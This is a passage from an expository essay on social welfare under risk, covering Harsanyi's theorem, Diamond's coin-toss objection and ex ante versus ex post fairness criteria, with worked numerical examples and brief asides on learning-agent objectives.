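Ann has an even chance of a or nothing in both cases, and Ben has an even chance of s or nothing. Both patients are indifferent, so by Pareto the planner is indifferent too. Since the planner maximizes expected utility,

½V(a, s) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s).

The terms on the right are easy to find. Ann is indifferent between her a for certain and a chance of a at a full dose, and Ben gets nothing either way. By Pareto, the planner must agree with Ann, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives V(0, s) = s × V(0, 1). Substituting both and multiplying by two gives

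V(a, s) = a × V(1, 0) + s × V(0, 1),

which is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

With full doses, Together is the Shared fate policy and Apart is Lottery, so by Pareto the planner must rank these two equally. Under expected utility, the value of Lottery is ½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1). If the planner thinks it equally good to treat Ann or Ben, this equals V(1, 0), the value of Fixed. Diamond objects to ranking Lottery and Fixed equally, while other critics object to ranking Lottery and Shared fate equally.

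### What the theorem does not establish

The theorem does not imply that everyone counts equally. A planner who gives Ann a weight of 3 and Ben a weight of 1 satisfies every assumption. The weights also mean little by themselves, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves every ranking the same.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This makes sense only if one person's well-being is comparable with another's. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, therefore separate the weighted-sum result, which they call the social aggregation theorem, from the unweighted one.

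The economist Amartya Sen raised a different doubt, about whether the numbers measure well-being at all. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain it with money. A person who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has utilities for which

U(1000) − U(500) < U(500) − U(0).

The inequality only restates the person's choice between gambles, so it doesn't show that the first $500 adds more happiness than the second. If utilities are positive, cubing the value of every prospect leaves the person's ranking of prospects unchanged but can reverse the inequality. Expected utility theory picks out one scale because, on that scale, a prospect's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. That doesn't show that the scale measures how well off anyone is.

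The doubt affects how much inequality the planner tolerates. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of 3.16. The planner then prefers the equal outcome. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism because it gives priority to gains for the worse-off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties a planner's attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk in a single life. The theorem leads to utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself, only on the assumption that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as its expected well-being. On that assumption, a bet with even odds of doubling a person's well-being or destroying it is as good as keeping what the person has, which they admit looks implausible at first. Mongin and Pivato take a middle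 position on Sen's criticism, accepting that the theorem needs a further assumption to support utilitarianism, but not that every such assumption must fail.

Sen's doubt does not help Ben, however. Fixed and Lottery produce the same total every day whether the planner adds up well-being or its square root, so they have the same value.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example where they do not. One person thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6, and another thinks it has a probability of 0.4. A policy gives the first person 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and gives the second person the reverse. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer the policy to one that gives everybody 0. But they agree only because each thinks the state that favors them is more likely, and they cannot both be right. Mongin and Pivato call this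 spurious unanimity. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and rank at least one pair of prospects alike, then no planner can maximize expected utility and always respect Pareto. A coin with known odds avoids this problem, so the dispute over Fixed and Lottery concerns the kind of case where the theorem is easiest to defend.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, compared two prospects that match Fixed and Lottery, with utilities in place of doses. The weighted sum with equal weights gives both prospects the same value, but Diamond objected that Lottery is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Robert Strotz had already published this example, or very similar ones, as a paradox about just income distribution, but Diamond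 turned it against Harsanyi.

Diamond blamed the independence axiom, or its counterpart for states of the world, the sure-thing principle. Fixed is a half chance of treating Ann plus another half chance of treating Ann. Lottery replaces one of these half chances with a half chance of treating Ben. If treating Ben is exactly as good as treating Ann, independence implies that Lottery is exactly as good as Fixed. Diamond accepted this reasoning for an individual, who may reasonably care only about the outcome, but not for a society, which may also care about how it reaches its decisions.

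Mongin and Pivato point out that rejecting expected utility is not enough to allow a preference for the coin. The planner must also give up statewise dominance, a much weaker principle that requires preferring a prospect whose result is better in every state. With a mild continuity assumption, this principle also implies that two prospects are equally good if their results are equally good in every state. Lottery's results are as good as Fixed's on both heads and tails, so anyone who judges prospects only by their results must be indifferent between them. Diamond's objection therefore also applies to the many alternatives to expected utility theory that keep statewise dominance.

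The example also depends on comparing levels of utility between people. As Sen observed, the coin looks fairer only if Ann with the dose is better off than Ben without it. Adding up utilities requires comparing only people's gains and losses.

People who prefer the coin may have different reasons, and a reply to one may not answer another. Some worry that a doctor who chooses Ann outright may be playing favorites. That worry is compatible with the theorem, because a planner who is otherwise indifferent can toss a coin whenever that prevents bias or resentment. Others think passing Ben over wrongs him, even if nobody is biased and he never finds out. Still others think an even spread of chances is better for society, even if no outcome of the toss is better for anyone than the same outcome without it. The last view is the hardest to reconcile with Harsanyi's assumptions.

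### An ex ante welfare function and its price

A planner who rejects independence for society can keep ex ante Pareto and let individuals go on maximizing expected utility. The objective is then a welfare of expected returns, with utilities in place of returns and a welfare function that favors equality:

W = f(U₁) + f(U₂) + … + f(Uₙ),

where f rises but flattens out. If f is the square root, Fixed scores √1 + √0 = 1 and Lottery scores √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, so the planner tosses the coin.

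Other functions have the same effect. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed an axiom in 1992 that makes the taste for lotteries explicit. If the planner is indifferent between two prospects and people disagree about which is better, then any random choice between the two is better than either. A second axiom makes the planner indifferent between a lottery with chances of ¾ and ¼ and one with the chances reversed, again if the two prospects are equally good. Together with ex ante Pareto and expected utility for individuals, these axioms lead to a welfare function that can include squares and products of people's expected utilities. A simple member of the family is

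W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂.

Giving the dose to Ann outright scores 1, a coin biased 3 to 1 in her favor scores 1.19, and a fair coin scores 1.25, so the score rises as the chances become more equal.

Giving up statewise dominance can mean sacrificing a lot of welfare. Suppose that holding the coin toss uses up part of the medicine, so that the winner gets only a fraction k of a dose, and that utility is proportional to the dose. Each patient's expected utility is then k/2, and a planner who uses the square root still prefers the toss as long as k is above one half. This planner would destroy 49 per cent of the medicine to hold the toss, even though the planner thinks either result is worse than giving Ann the whole dose. The sacrifice is smaller if f is closer to a straight line. If f(U) = U^0.9, the planner gives up at most about 7 per cent. But any planner who strictly prefers the toss will give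 up some medicine for it, if the loss can be made small enough. Someone who thinks Ben is owed a chance may find a small loss reasonable, since we accept losses for fair procedures elsewhere, but losing half the dose is much harder to defend.

### Harsanyi's 1975 defence

Harsanyi replied in an article whose title asked whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality, by which he meant the rules of expected utility. He first answered that they do not, and that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen responded that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are. Diamond's example tests whether rationality requires independence, so appealing to that axiom will not persuade anyone who rejected it after considering the example. The drawbacks of giving up statewise dominance provide a better argument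 for Harsanyi's side, because that argument doesn't assume expected utility.

His second, more original answer was that Fixed looks unfair only because the example begins too late, after chance has already decided who is Ann and who is Ben. He argued that a full analysis would include that earlier chance, which he called the "great lottery of life". This draws on another of his theorems, in which an impartial observer ranks societies while imagining an equal chance of being each of their members. Under Fixed, the observer has a half chance of being Ann, who gets the dose. Under Lottery, the observer has a quarter chance of being Ann and winning and a quarter chance of being Ben and winning, so the coin toss leaves the observer's total chance of getting the dose at one half.

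Simon Grant and three co-authors answered this in 2010 by separating the two kinds of chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, summarize the result. The observer faces an identity lottery, which settles whose life the observer will have, and an outcome lottery, which settles what happens to society. Harsanyi treats a half chance from either source in the same way. Grant and colleagues apply independence only to mixtures of identity lotteries in which the outcome lottery stays fixed. With some further assumptions, the observer's value is then

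V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zᵢ is the probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility from the outcome lottery and φᵢ is an increasing function. They call this generalized utilitarianism. If every φᵢ is a straight line with the same slope, it reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The φ functions are concave exactly when the observer would rather face a risk in the outcome lottery, which decides what happens, than a similar risk in the identity lottery, which decides whether the observer is born as Ann or someone else. If both functions are the square root, Fixed scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and Lottery scores ½ × 0.71 + ½ × 0.71 = 0.71. The observer in Harsanyi's own thought experiment then prefers Lottery, as Diamond does.

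Harsanyi's second answer therefore works only if an imaginary chance of having been Ann is as good as a real chance of getting the dose. Ben has reason to doubt that. He never had a chance of being Ann, and an observer's imagining that they might have been either person gave him no chance of getting the dose.

### Unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome replied that one can accept the preference for the coin and keep the independence axiom. If it is unfair to pass Ben over, then "Ben goes without after a fair draw" and "Ben goes without because nobody gave him a chance" are different outcomes, and the second is worse. The economist Edi Karni made a related argument in 1996. If being passed over lowers Ben's utility from 0 to −0.2, Fixed has a total utility of 0.8 and Lottery has a total of 1, so a planner who adds up utilities prefers the coin. Independence no longer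 implies that the two are equally good, because either outcome of Lottery is better than the outcome of Fixed.

This works well against the view that passing Ben over wrongs him. If an unfair procedure is bad for Ben, a list of outcomes that omits it is incomplete, and the error in Diamond's example is in the description rather than the axiom. The planner also avoids the large sacrifices that the square-root function can require, since with a total of 0.8 for Fixed, holding the draw is worth losing at most 20 per cent of the dose.

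One worry is that redescribing outcomes makes the axioms empty. Anyone who violates independence can say that the outcomes were different, because one came with regret or happened on a different day. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The axioms then rule out some preferences, but which ones depends on a judgment about which differences matter, and people who disagree about fairness will make that judgment differently.

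Treating history as part of an outcome also causes a problem for the proof of the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version combines people's outcomes freely, which they defend by arguing that ethics may consider any logically possible case, even one that could never occur in practice. But some combinations are logically impossible if outcomes include their history, since Ben can't receive "a dose won in a fair draw" if there was no draw. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that other proofs do without free recombination, but that these are harder to follow and may not fix the weights uniquely.

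Broome's reply also needs someone who is worse off because of the unfairness. A person who thinks an even spread of chances is better for society but no better for Ben cannot include that difference in anyone's utility. If all individuals are indifferent but the planner is not, the planner violates the Pareto principle. Redescribing the outcomes therefore does not save Harsanyi's theorem from this version of the objection, and the planner has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions.

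### The second toss

The charge of dynamic inconsistency is that a planner who prefers the coin cannot carry out the plan. Suppose the planner tosses it and it lands heads, so Ann should get the dose. The planner now faces the original choice again, between giving Ann the dose outright and tossing a coin for it. The planner still prefers tossing, and so tosses again, and then again. If each toss wastes a tenth of the remaining medicine, a planner with the square-root function will still choose to toss every time, and after ten tosses only 35 per cent of the dose is left.

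Arguments of this kind have been important in defending expected utility. Mongin and Pivato note that the economist Peter Hammond defended a version of utilitarianism by appealing to a planner's consistency over time and to a proof that links such consistency to the expected utility axioms.

In 1989, Mark Machina answered with the example of a mother who has two children and one treat. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to let chance decide. The losing child cites that preference and asks for another draw, but she refuses because the child has already had a chance. Machina argued that the charge of inconsistency depends on an unstated premise, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. He rejected that premise, holding that a risk someone has already borne still counts.

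The calculation supports the mother's position. Before the first toss, a plan to give Ann the dose on heads gives each patient a chance of one half, and scores 1.41 with the square-root function. A plan to toss again after heads gives Ann a chance of one quarter and Ben three quarters, and scores √0.25 + √0.75 = 1.37. A planner who judges the whole plan does not want the second toss, since it would be unfair to Ann. The charge therefore succeeds only against a planner who forgets the first toss or regards it as irrelevant. Broome's reply also advises against a second toss, but because Ben's going without the dose no longer means that he was passed over once the draw has taken place.

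A drawback of Machina's answer is that the planner must know about the past. If Ben won the last three draws, or if chance decided who reached the clinic first, the planner has to judge whether those events already gave him his chance. The same reasoning could extend to Harsanyi's lottery of life, since the chance that made Ann the preferred patient is also over. Someone who defends tossing a coin therefore needs a reason to count the toss but not the accident of birth. One possible reason is that a chance can be fair to Ben only if he existed when it occurred. This would exclude the lottery of life, but the planner would still have to consider whether chance decided the order of the queue at the clinic.

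### Myerson's timing effect

A related problem arises even if nobody tosses a coin. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson drew attention to what he called the timing effect, which occurs when a rule for social choice gives different results depending on whether society applies it before or after some uncertainty is resolved. In an example of this effect from Mongin and Pivato, a planner chooses between two policies, and there are two equally likely states.

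| Policy | First person, state 1 | Second person, state 1 | First person, state 2 | Second person, state 2 | Expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 9 | 81 | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| m′ | 25 | 64 | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Both people prefer m beforehand. A planner who adds the square roots of expected utilities also prefers m, which scores 13.42 to m′'s 13.34. If the planner waits until the state is known, then in either state m scores √9 + √81 = 12 and m′ scores √25 + √64 = 13. The planner then chooses m′, although both people preferred m before the state was known.

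A weighted sum does not have this problem. With equal weights, m scores 90 and m′ scores 89, both beforehand and in each state. This gives Harsanyi's side a more practical argument than the appeal to rationality. If two officials share the same concern for equality, but one decides before the uncertainty ends and the other after, they can make opposite choices, whereas two officials who add up utilities will agree.

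Machina's answer also helps here. A planner who counts past risks will stay with m in either state, because the person who ended up with 9 had an even chance of 81. But the planner must have been there at the start or have a reliable record of the chances. The planner must also leave someone at 9 who could have had 25, because of a chance that person no longer has. A planner who always waits to learn the state before choosing also avoids the inconsistency, but only by overruling what both people wanted beforehand.

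### When individuals do not maximize expected utility

All the arguments so far assume that individuals maximize expected utility, but some philosophers have more recently dropped this assumption. Under expected utility, a half chance of a dose is worth half as much to Ben as a dose. If a half chance is worth more than that to both Ann and Ben, say 0.7 of a dose, Lottery gives them a total of 1.4 and Fixed gives them 1. A utilitarian planner who adds up the value of people's prospects then favors Lottery, even without any special concern for equality.

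Whether this works depends on how people value chances. In rank-dependent utility theory, one of the main alternatives to expected utility, a function r adjusts the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Philosophers who defend the theory as a standard of rational choice usually make r convex, so that a half chance of a good is worth less than half the good. With r(p) = p², it is worth a quarter of the good. The total is then 0.5 for Lottery and 1 for Fixed, and the utilitarian planner chooses Fixed because risk is bad for both patients.

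A planner who also dislikes inequality might still toss the coin. If the planner takes the square root of each prospect's value, Lottery scores √0.25 + √0.25 = 1, the same as Fixed, because the planner's dislike of inequality and the patients' dislike of risk cancel out. In general, if all patients have the same attitude to risk and the planner respects ex ante Pareto, the planner prefers the coin only if the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk, which rank-dependent theory does not guarantee.

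A different theory treats chances as goods in themselves. The first few percentage points of a chance may be worth more than the last few. If so, giving two people a half chance each at a dose has more total value than giving one of them the dose for certain. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which diminishing returns to chances would explain. On this theory, any planner who does not favor inequality will prefer the coin. But the theory may also recommend a biased coin. If extra chances lose value faster for Ann than for Ben, giving Ben the larger chance produces the most total value, and many people who wanted a fair coin would object.

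This argument preserves a utilitarian sum but not Harsanyi's theorem, because the individuals no longer satisfy his assumptions. A planner who strictly prefers the coin still violates statewise dominance unless the value of the chance is part of each outcome.

Dropping expected utility isn't enough to justify tossing the coin, either. McCarthy and colleagues derive a ranking for society from three axioms about Pareto and impartiality, which are weaker than Harsanyi's and don't require anyone to maximize expected utility. The ranking still gives no weight to equality before or after chance has settled the result. The axioms amount to a version of Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. This observer has a half chance of a dose under both Fixed and Lottery, so the two are equally good however much a half chance is worth.

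## Judging the distribution of outcomes once chance has settled

A coin toss gives Ann and Ben equal chances, but one of them still goes without a dose. A planner who takes the ex post view judges a policy by the distributions of well-being it can produce. If this planner dislikes inequality, Lottery is no better than Fixed, and Shared fate is better than both because the patients always end up equal. The planner can keep statewise dominance, which a planner who insists on the coin toss has to give up. But the ex post planner violates ex ante Pareto, because they will sometimes reject a policy that everyone affected prefers.

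### The equally distributed equivalent

The most developed version of this view comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a rule with two steps. In each state, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. This level is the equally distributed equivalent. The planner then averages these levels over the states. A common formula for the first step is

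e(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n),

where u₁ to uₙ are people's levels of well-being and φ is an increasing function that flattens out. If φ is the square root, the planner averages the square roots and squares the result. For (1, 0) this gives 0.5² = 0.25, so a full dose for one patient and nothing for the other is as good as 0.25 for each. Fixed and Lottery both score 0.25. Shared fate scores 1 on good days and 0 on bad ones, which averages 0.5.

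Without the squaring, the planner can reject a policy that both patients prefer. Suppose the alternative to Shared fate gives each patient a certain 0.3. A planner who only averages the square roots scores Shared fate at 0.5 and the alternative at √0.3, or about 0.55, and so chooses the alternative. But both patients expect 0.5 from Shared fate, and neither policy ever makes them unequal. The planner's dislike of inequality has become a dislike of risk that the patients don't share. With the squaring, the scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the planner chooses Shared fate.

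This also helps a designer choose between formulas that rank outcomes the same way when no chance is involved. Of the three versions of Nash welfare, only the geometric mean gives x when everyone has x, so only its average over episodes follows Fleurbaey's rule. The minimum and the power means also give x in that case, as does the generalized Gini function if its weights add up to 1.

Fleurbaey derives the rule from three conditions:

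- A policy is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state.
- If neither policy ever creates inequality and everyone expects more from one of them, that one is better.
- If neither policy involves risk and one gives everybody more, that one is better.

Suppose a policy gives only Ann a dose on heads and gives both patients a dose on tails. The result on heads is as good as 0.25 for each, so the first condition lets the planner replace it with (0.25, 0.25). Ann and Ben now face the same gamble, 0.25 or 1, and each expects 0.625. By the second condition, the policy is worth 0.625. The averaging comes from respecting people's own expectations when they all face the same risk, and none of the conditions directly requires the planner to maximize expected utility.

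If φ is strictly concave, the planner is sure to respect those expectations only when people are equal in every state. Fleurbaey shows that a planner can respect them whenever people rank in the same order from worst-off to best-off in every state. A planner who does this and meets some mild conditions, including treating everyone equally, must use the expected generalized Gini function. Suppose the weights are 0.75 for the worse-off person and 0.25 for the better-off, and Ben has 1 for certain. Like Ann, the planner is then indifferent between her having 4 for certain and her having an even chance of 3 or 5. The weights can still make the planner as averse to inequality as we like.

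### Overruling a unanimous preference

Lottery scores 0.25, and giving each patient 0.3 for certain scores 0.3. The planner therefore chooses the certain 0.3, even though each patient expects 0.5 from Lottery and total well-being falls from 1 to 0.6. With the square root, this planner will give up almost half of the total to avoid having a loser, which is as much as the ex ante planner would give up for a fair draw.

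Fleurbaey's defence is that a fully informed evaluator, who knew how the coin would land, would see that one patient was going to get 1 and the other nothing, and that the loser would be better off with 0.3. Ann and Ben agree on Lottery only because neither knows who will lose. The planner doesn't know either, but an impartial planner doesn't need to, because the distribution is the same on heads and tails. The planner can therefore work out what the informed evaluator would choose. Under Shared fate, by contrast, the planner can't tell whether both patients will win or both will lose, and has no better information than they do.

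In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) compares tossing a coin for a prize to a case where the planner knows that Ann will get the prize, but Ann and Ben believe that a coin will decide. Few people would want the planner to rely on Ann and Ben's mistaken odds. Fleurbaey argues that in a real toss, too, the eventual loser has false hopes and the eventual winner has false fears.

This shows that the agreement before the toss hides a conflict of interest, but not how to resolve it. An informed utilitarian would choose Lottery, because a total of 1 is more than 0.6. Fleurbaey accepts that adding up utilities satisfies all his conditions. The preference for 0.3 comes from the planner's aversion to inequality, and the defence only removes one objection to acting on it.

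Another possible objection is that a truly random draw has no result to know in advance, so the patients are not ignorant of anything. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from ignorance of facts, and that even when a draw is truly random, someone who knows the final state knows more. This reply is weaker for truly random draws, because when the planner chooses, neither patient is yet the one who will lose.

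Another objection is that people have a right to take risks and should accept the consequences. If Ann and Ben understand the odds and both want the toss, the planner looks paternalistic. Fleurbaey answers that when we hold people responsible for something, we usually leave it out when assessing how well off they are. People are responsible for the gambles they choose but not for their luck, so the planner should, if anything, ignore their expected utility and still count their luck. He also distinguishes ranking outcomes from forbidding choices, since stopping people from taking risks may leave everyone equal but miserable. Neither answer fully meets the objection, because someone can still think that a person who freely agreed to a fair bet has no complaint about losing it.

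The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse question whether there is any fixed point at which chance has settled. Mongin and Pivato explain the three philosophers' argument that a result under one description is still an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. Suppose a treatment gives each of two patients an independent 50% chance of recovery. If the planner takes the treatment itself as the result and values it at 0.5 for each patient, the score is 0.5. If the planner waits to see who recovers, the possible results are (1, 1), (0, 0) and two cases with one recovery, and the average score is 0.375. A second treatment that leaves each patient at 0.4 for certain is worse than the first if the planner scores the treatment itself, but better if the planner waits. The designer of a learning agent makes this choice by deciding when an episode ends and what the returns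 measure.

Public insurance gives a more sympathetic example of overruling people's expectations. Fleurbaey considers a compulsory scheme that fully insures everyone at the same premium, where poor people have a low risk of a loss and much richer people have a high risk. If enough people are high-risk, the poor group expects to lose from the scheme, so a planner concerned about the group with the worst prospects rejects it. But the scheme helps the poor people who do suffer the loss, who are the worst-off of all, and harms only the poor people who turn out to be lucky. A planner who cares enough about the final distribution will approve it.

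### People whose outcomes are not at stake

Under Fleurbaey's rule, the best choice for one person can depend on how well off an unaffected person is. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 5 or 0, and the planner uses the expected minimum. If Ben has 6 either way, Ann is always worse off than Ben, so the gamble scores 2.5 and the planner accepts it. If Ben has 2, the minimum under the gamble is 2 or 0, which averages 1, so the planner refuses. A designer who leaves people out of the calculation because the agent can't affect them may therefore change the agent's choices, which couldn't happen if the agent used the expected sum.

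The dead are the people who most clearly face no further risk. If past generations count, a planner has to know how well off they were before deciding which risks their descendants may take. If they don't count, the ranking of policies can change as people die. It seems natural to require the planner to approve a policy that exposes only some people to risk, if it exposes them equally and they all expect to gain. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement conflicts with dominance and any aversion to inequality. The table gives an example with two equally likely states.

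| Policy | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann alone takes a risk | 4.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Both take the same risk | 2.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 |

Ann expects 2.01 when she alone takes a risk, so the requirement ranks that policy above the one with no risk. When both take the risk, they expect only 1.99 each, so that policy ranks below the one with no risk. Ann's gamble must therefore rank above the shared gamble. But on heads the shared gamble gives 2.99 each, instead of 4.01 for Ann and 2 for the other person, and on tails it gives 0.99 each, instead of 0.01 for Ann and 2 for the other person. The total is only 0.03 lower in each case, so a planner who dislikes inequality even moderately prefers the result of the shared gamble whichever way the coin lands. For a planner who dislikes inequality less, smaller differences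 produce the same contradiction. Only planners who rank policies by a weighted sum avoid it.

This result is harder to dismiss than Harsanyi's theorem, because it doesn't rely on people agreeing to a gamble that one of them is sure to lose. Fleurbaey calls it a serious challenge, but replies that worrying about falling below one's ancestors is reasonable and resembles common ideas of sustainability. Under the expected Gini function, people who will be better off than their ancestors in every state can take any risk. He also argues that leaving out past generations would cause little inconsistency in practice, since most decisions affect the people making them.

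### Catastrophes and correlated losses

A planner who favors equal outcomes will want people to gain or lose together. But many people think one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over separate accidents. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney studied this conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He defined risk equity as a preference for spreading a given total risk of death more evenly, and catastrophe aversion as a preference for fewer people dying at once, given the same expected number of deaths.

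Keeney proved that if a planner ranks policies by the expected value of a function of the number of deaths, risk equity makes the planner risk-prone. The two-person case shows why. Let v(k) be the value of k deaths. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, the value is v(1). If each person has an independent half chance of dying, it is ¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2). Preferring the equal risks therefore requires

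½v(0) + ½v(2) > v(1).

This says that an even chance of no deaths or two is better than one death for certain. Catastrophe aversion requires the opposite.

The same thing happens with smaller risks. If we equalize two people's independent risks of death, from 30 and 10 per cent to 20 per cent each, the chance that both die rises from 3 to 4 per cent, and the chance that neither dies rises from 63 to 64 per cent. The chance of exactly one death falls from 34 to 32 per cent.

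The conflict depends on how the risks are related. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, by Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, points out that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits the relevance of his result to real disasters. The paper extends his result to dependent risks and works out when more correlation between two risks makes a catastrophe worse. When risks are dependent, two people can have the same risk but never die together, as when a coin toss decides which of them dies.

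Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six equity conditions for two people exposed to a public hazard and identified the largest sets of them that a planner can satisfy at once. He did this both for planners who only rank the possibilities and for planners who maximize expected utility. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) did the same for conditions about the number of deaths, equal chances and equal results. Both papers found several such sets, so a planner has to choose between them.

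The table compares three ways of giving two people an even chance of 1 or 0. The middle columns use the square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule and the CVaR of the total, at level 0.5. The last column applies the same CVaR to the equally distributed equivalent.

| How the two outcomes are related | Average equivalent | CVaR of the total | CVaR of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one person loses | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
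| Independent | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both lose or neither does | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks shared losses highest, while CVaR of the total ranks them lowest. Both combine people's outcomes before judging the distribution, but an agent that guards against a low total will spread losses across states, and one that guards against inequality will make them occur together.

Adding risk aversion to Fleurbaey's rule, as in the last column, can also reverse its ranking. For Lottery and Shared fate, this happens at any α below 2/3. The agent would then refuse a gamble that everyone wants and that always leaves everyone equal. Fleurbaey assumes that a person's average utility correctly measures their prospects, so the utilities already include any appropriate caution about personal risk. A designer who adds CVaR to such utilities needs a separate reason for society to be more cautious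 than its members.

Fleurbaey doubts that catastrophe aversion is such a reason. In his 2006 paper he argues that it is fairer to give n people a 1/n chance of all gaining $10 than to give one of them $10 for certain. By symmetry, a 1/n chance that all of them lose $10 is better than a certain loss for one, and he regards an early death as a larger loss of the same kind. But he accepts two exceptions. Someone may want to minimize the number of people who suffer a terrible loss, even at the cost of more inequality. A disaster may also prevent many later people from existing, and at worst end human life. The second exception depends on counting those later people, and a planner who already counts them needs no special aversion to catastrophe.

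Evidence about what people prefer doesn't settle the matter. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compares the certain death of one unidentified person among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. When N is large, the independent risks leave about a 37 per cent chance of no deaths and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The results suggested that most people preferred the certain loss. This supports catastrophe aversion for this kind of choice, but later research has found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

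### Criteria that combine fair chances and fair results

Many people rank Shared fate above Lottery and Lottery above Fixed, but purely ex ante rules can't distinguish Shared fate from Lottery, and impartial ex post rules can't distinguish Lottery from Fixed. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the fairness of the process from the fairness of how deaths are eventually distributed. According to Mongin and Pivato, Keeney and Winkler added together a term for each kind of fairness and a third for avoiding catastrophe.

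A simple compromise takes a weighted average of an ex ante score and an ex post score:

λ × W(E(G)) + (1 − λ) × E(W(G)), with λ between 0 and 1.

If W is the square-root equivalent and λ is one half, Fixed scores 0.25, Lottery 0.375 and Shared fate 0.5.

The economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different method in 1997. The planner keeps a set of weightings, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among all pairs of person and state. A policy's score is the lowest weighted average that any of them gives it. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the method with four weightings:

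| Weights (Ann heads, Ann tails, Ben heads, Ben tails) | Fixed | Lottery | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

This resembles the dual form of CVaR, where an adversary chooses the worst weights. Pooled CVaR scores the three policies the same because its adversary can move weight between all four pairs. Here the permitted weightings must give heads and tails half the total weight each, but they can favor one person. The adversary can therefore lower the score most when the same person always loses, and can't lower it when both people always get the same outcome. Mongin and Pivato note that it isn't clear how to choose the set of weightings or what the weights mean.

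Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin argued in 2004 that this method is one of many. Their more general formula averages two results, one from summarizing over chance and then people, and the other from summarizing over people and then chance. It allows different ways of computing each summary. They require the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if people agree both before and after the draw. Kota Saito used a similar approach in 2013 for individuals who themselves care about fairness.

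Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) say in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that these combined criteria typically violate both ex ante Pareto and dominance. The half-and-half criterion violates ex ante Pareto by ranking a certain 0.4 for each patient above Lottery, which scores 0.375, though both patients expect 0.5 from Lottery. It violates dominance by ranking Lottery above a policy that always gives Ann 1.2 and Ben nothing, which scores 0.3, though that outcome is better than either result of Lottery. The violations are smaller than under the pure rules. The planner overrules the patients' preference for Lottery only when the alternative guarantees each of them more than 0.375, whereas the pure ex post planner does so for anything above 0.25. Ann's certain benefit has to reach 1.5 before the planner gives up the coin toss, compared with 2 for the pure ex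 ante planner. Someone who regards Pareto and dominance as strict requirements will think the compromise has two faults where each pure rule has one, but someone who only wants to keep the violations small may find it attractive.

Another way to value fair chances is to count their effects on people's lives. In his 2006 paper, Fleurbaey lets a person's well-being depend on the prospects they lived with as well as the final result. Suppose well-being is the average of the two, and the planner ranks options by the expected value of the lowest well-being. Under Fixed, the lowest is Ben's 0. Under Lottery, the loser has an expectation of 0.5 and a result of 0, so the lowest is 0.25. Under Shared fate, the lowest is either 0.75 or 0.25, which averages 0.5. This gives the desired ranking and keeps dominance. But it works only if the patients know about their chances, and it favors delaying the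 draw so that they can hope for longer.

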